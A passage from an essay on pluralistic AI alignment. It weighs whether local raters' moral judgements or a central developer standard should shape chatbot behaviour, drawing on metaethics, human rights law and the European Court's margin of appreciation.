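This objection is dangerous if it allows a developer to dismiss any rating it dislikes as the product of a bad upbringing. Kukathas makes this point about women who accept their community's customs, arguing that ignoring their stated wishes on the grounds that they lack autonomy also denies them autonomy. He treats acceptance as weaker than consent, but still as a reason for caution before overriding a practice.

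A developer could respond by asking the widow for her reasons, offering answers she had not considered and letting her change her mind. If she still prefers the traditional reply, the developer has much better evidence that she values it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and stop treating combined preferences as the target. They would have the people affected negotiate norms that suit each system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and train the system to follow them. Ratings would then help a model learn what a norm means in practice.

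### Realism, relativism and constructivism

The weight a local rating deserves also depends on what makes a moral judgement correct. Philosophers disagree about this, and the table gives three of their main answers.

| View | What makes a moral judgement correct | What a local rating provides |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks | Testimony, which is worth as much as the rater is reliable |
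| Relativism | The standards of a particular community | Evidence of what those standards are |
| Constructivism | What people would accept under fair conditions | A claim or objection that a fair procedure should take into account |

A realist can have good reasons to consult locals. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how a large group can be more reliable than its members. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it is wrong just as often. Raters who grew up with the same prejudice are neither independent nor reliable about it, so a large local majority may add little evidence. Steingrüber and Baum note that experts can use the theorem too, by voting among themselves.

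According to moral relativism, a community's standards determine what is right within it. Even so, a rating is only evidence of those standards, because a rater can misunderstand her community's rules or ignore them when she is tired. Relativism also requires deciding which community counts, since one rater may belong to a parish, a profession and a country with different standards.

Constructivists think moral principles are correct because people would agree to them in the right circumstances. T. M. Scanlon, for example, asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, one rater's reasonable objection can matter more than the approval of a hundred others who have only a mild preference. Constructivists therefore need to know the raters' reasons, which a vote count does not record.

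Moral disagreement between communities does not show that relativism is true. People also disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, and one side is wrong. Some apparent moral disagreements come from different circumstances. One town may expect neighbours to visit a mourner immediately and another to wait a week, although both are trying to show respect.

A more careful version of the argument claims that relativism, or something like it, best explains why moral disagreement persists even among informed people. In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that differences in moral codes are better explained by people growing up with different ways of life than by most of them perceiving objective values badly. But Mackie concluded that there are no objective values and that ordinary moral claims are false, which is not relativism. Constructivists can also accept much of his explanation. Persistent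 disagreement is therefore some evidence against realism, but it does not favor relativism over the other alternatives.

Relativism would not establish a duty to defer to locals either. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams criticised people who reason that "right" means only "right for a given society", and that it is therefore wrong to interfere with other societies. Their conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to everyone, but if their premise is true, no moral judgement can apply to everyone. If the developer's own society approves of spreading sexual equality, a relativist has to accept that spreading it is right by that society's standards. A duty to defer requires a separate principle of toleration or respect, which a moral realist can also hold.

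Gabriel thinks the debate about objective values matters less for AI than it first appears, because developers can only give a model somebody's beliefs about value, whether or not objective values exist. A community's shared beliefs are useful, in Gabriel's view, because they help people cooperate. Steingrüber and Baum regard uncertainty as the rational response to so much disagreement, but they notice a tension in using it to argue for democracy. The argument requires someone who is unsure about morality in general to be fairly confident that coercion is wrong. They suggest that this may be consistent, since people can be more certain of some moral claims than of others. These differences in certainty would also justify giving locals more freedom to decide how a model handles condolences than how it handles violence.

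### The case for a central standard

The best argument for a central standard is that a model trained on a community's ratings might refuse a person help when her neighbours would rather she didn't get it. Supporters can make this argument without believing that developers are wiser than everyone else.

A central standard can protect people from the local majority. Under it, a woman who asks how to leave a violent husband gets the same help in every town, whatever the people around her think of divorce. A gay teenager or someone losing their faith can get honest answers in private, perhaps for the first time. If local raters had trained the model, the majority whose judgement these people fear would have influenced the only advice they could seek without its knowledge. Many constitutions protect basic rights from local majorities for the same reason.

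A central standard also makes it clear who is responsible, because one company publishes the rules, tests the model against them and answers for the result. Local raters are usually anonymous and cannot compensate anyone for harm. With hundreds of local standards, outside evaluators would also have hundreds of models to examine, and a dangerous fault in one could go unnoticed for a long time.

A model can be consistent without giving everyone identical answers. A single rule can tell it to offer religious comfort to people who have mentioned a faith and to follow local customs when describing a funeral. The model would speak differently to a Catholic in Manila and an atheist in Berlin while applying the same principle to both. Local people could supply the facts about customs without gaining the power to override anyone's rights.

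This is a strong case, but it depends on the central standard being good, because a bad one spreads its mistakes to everybody. A central standard protects people who disagree with their neighbours, but it does nothing for those who disagree with the centre, such as a devout villager who finds every widely available chatbot condescending about religion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values", and Kukathas's doubts about central power apply to companies as well as states.

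Clear responsibility also does little for people who cannot enforce it. Speakers of a small language may be able to read a company's rules but have no realistic way to change them. For this reason, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a problem of governance. He would ask whether a model is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides, and would look to institutions that let affected communities contest the answers to these questions. Without such institutions, a company that sets a central standard is accountable mainly to its owners and its home government.

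### A shared minimum with local discretion

The case for a central standard is strongest on safety, basic rights and access to help, while the case for local authority is strongest on custom and tone. An obvious compromise is to set a minimum standard for everyone and let communities decide the rest.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose a three-tier framework in *Personalisation within bounds*. In the top tier, the company providing the model must apply fixed restrictions on content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. The middle tier contains optional rules set by that company or by another organisation that builds a product with the model. Users' own preferences form the bottom tier, and no tier may override one above it.

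A community has no tier of its own in this framework. A parish could set rules in the middle tier by building its own chatbot, but a parish without the money or skill would have to rely on its members' individual settings. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues also leave open which principles, apart from the law, should determine the restrictions. The law alone makes a poor minimum because some countries punish people for leaving a religion or for speaking favourably about homosexuality, so a model that had to obey every local law could end up enforcing the restrictions that Kymlicka rejects.

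Human rights are the most common alternative. González Barman and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because many countries already accept it, at least in law. Gabriel says that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found reasons within their own traditions to support human rights. But he also says that rights against violence and interference, which have wide support, leave most of a chatbot's behaviour undecided, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a model.

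Okin's history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows that even a minimum set of rights can reflect the people who wrote it. The Declaration grants women equal rights, but she argues that many of its other provisions assume households headed by men. It protects the family's privacy and honour and guards individuals against the state, although women often face more danger from husbands and fathers. A later convention on discrimination against women required equal rights in marriage, but at the time of Okin's talk, countries including India, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Israel had signed or ratified it with reservations, many on religious or cultural grounds. Agreement on minimum rights was therefore weakest on a subject where women needed protection from their own communities.

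European human rights law has combined a minimum standard with local discretion for decades. The European Court of Human Rights allows each state a *margin of appreciation*, some freedom to decide how to apply a right in its own conditions. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the court considered the conviction of a publisher whose book for schoolchildren included a frank section on sex. It found no violation of free expression, because European countries had no uniform conception of morals and national authorities were better placed to judge what morals required in their own countries. But the court kept the power to review their decisions.

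The European Court of Human Rights gives states less discretion over intimate matters. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the government defended a law against sex between men in Northern Ireland partly by pointing to moral opinion there. The court ruled against it because a state needs especially serious reasons to interfere with such a private part of life. By contrast, in *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011), the court allowed Italy to keep crucifixes in state-school classrooms.

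A similar approach would give a community wide discretion over whether a library's chatbot mentions God in a condolence, and almost none over whether it tells a gay teenager that he deserves punishment. Someone outside the community would also supervise how it used that discretion. Jeffrey Dudgeon could take his complaint to judges outside Northern Ireland, and a user who objects to a local rule for a chatbot would need a comparable outside body to appeal to. A company's complaints form would be a poor substitute if the same company wrote the rule.

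The doctrine has a weakness that would carry over to AI. The court often allows states more freedom where European countries disagree. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that this fails minorities, because the governments whose practices the court compares mostly represent majorities. If a developer set its minimum by looking for values that most communities share, that minimum would do little to protect a group that most communities treat badly.

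Who sets the minimum is therefore crucial, and none of the candidates is satisfactory alone. Developers now set much of it through documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but their right to decide for everyone was in question from the start. Governments have, at best, a mandate from their own citizens, and some would use it against minorities. International treaties have broader support but are vague about chatbots and slow to change. A global vote would need rules and a list of voters, which raises Goodin's difficulty again.

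People can still make the choice less arbitrary. Those most at risk from local majorities should help write the minimum, because they know which protections they would need, and they would lose the most if it were too weak. A body independent of the developer and the local majority should hear complaints about how a model applies the minimum. The minimum should also be open to revision. Gabriel points out that past societies accepted serious injustices without recognising them, and the people who write rules for AI today may be making the same kind of mistake.
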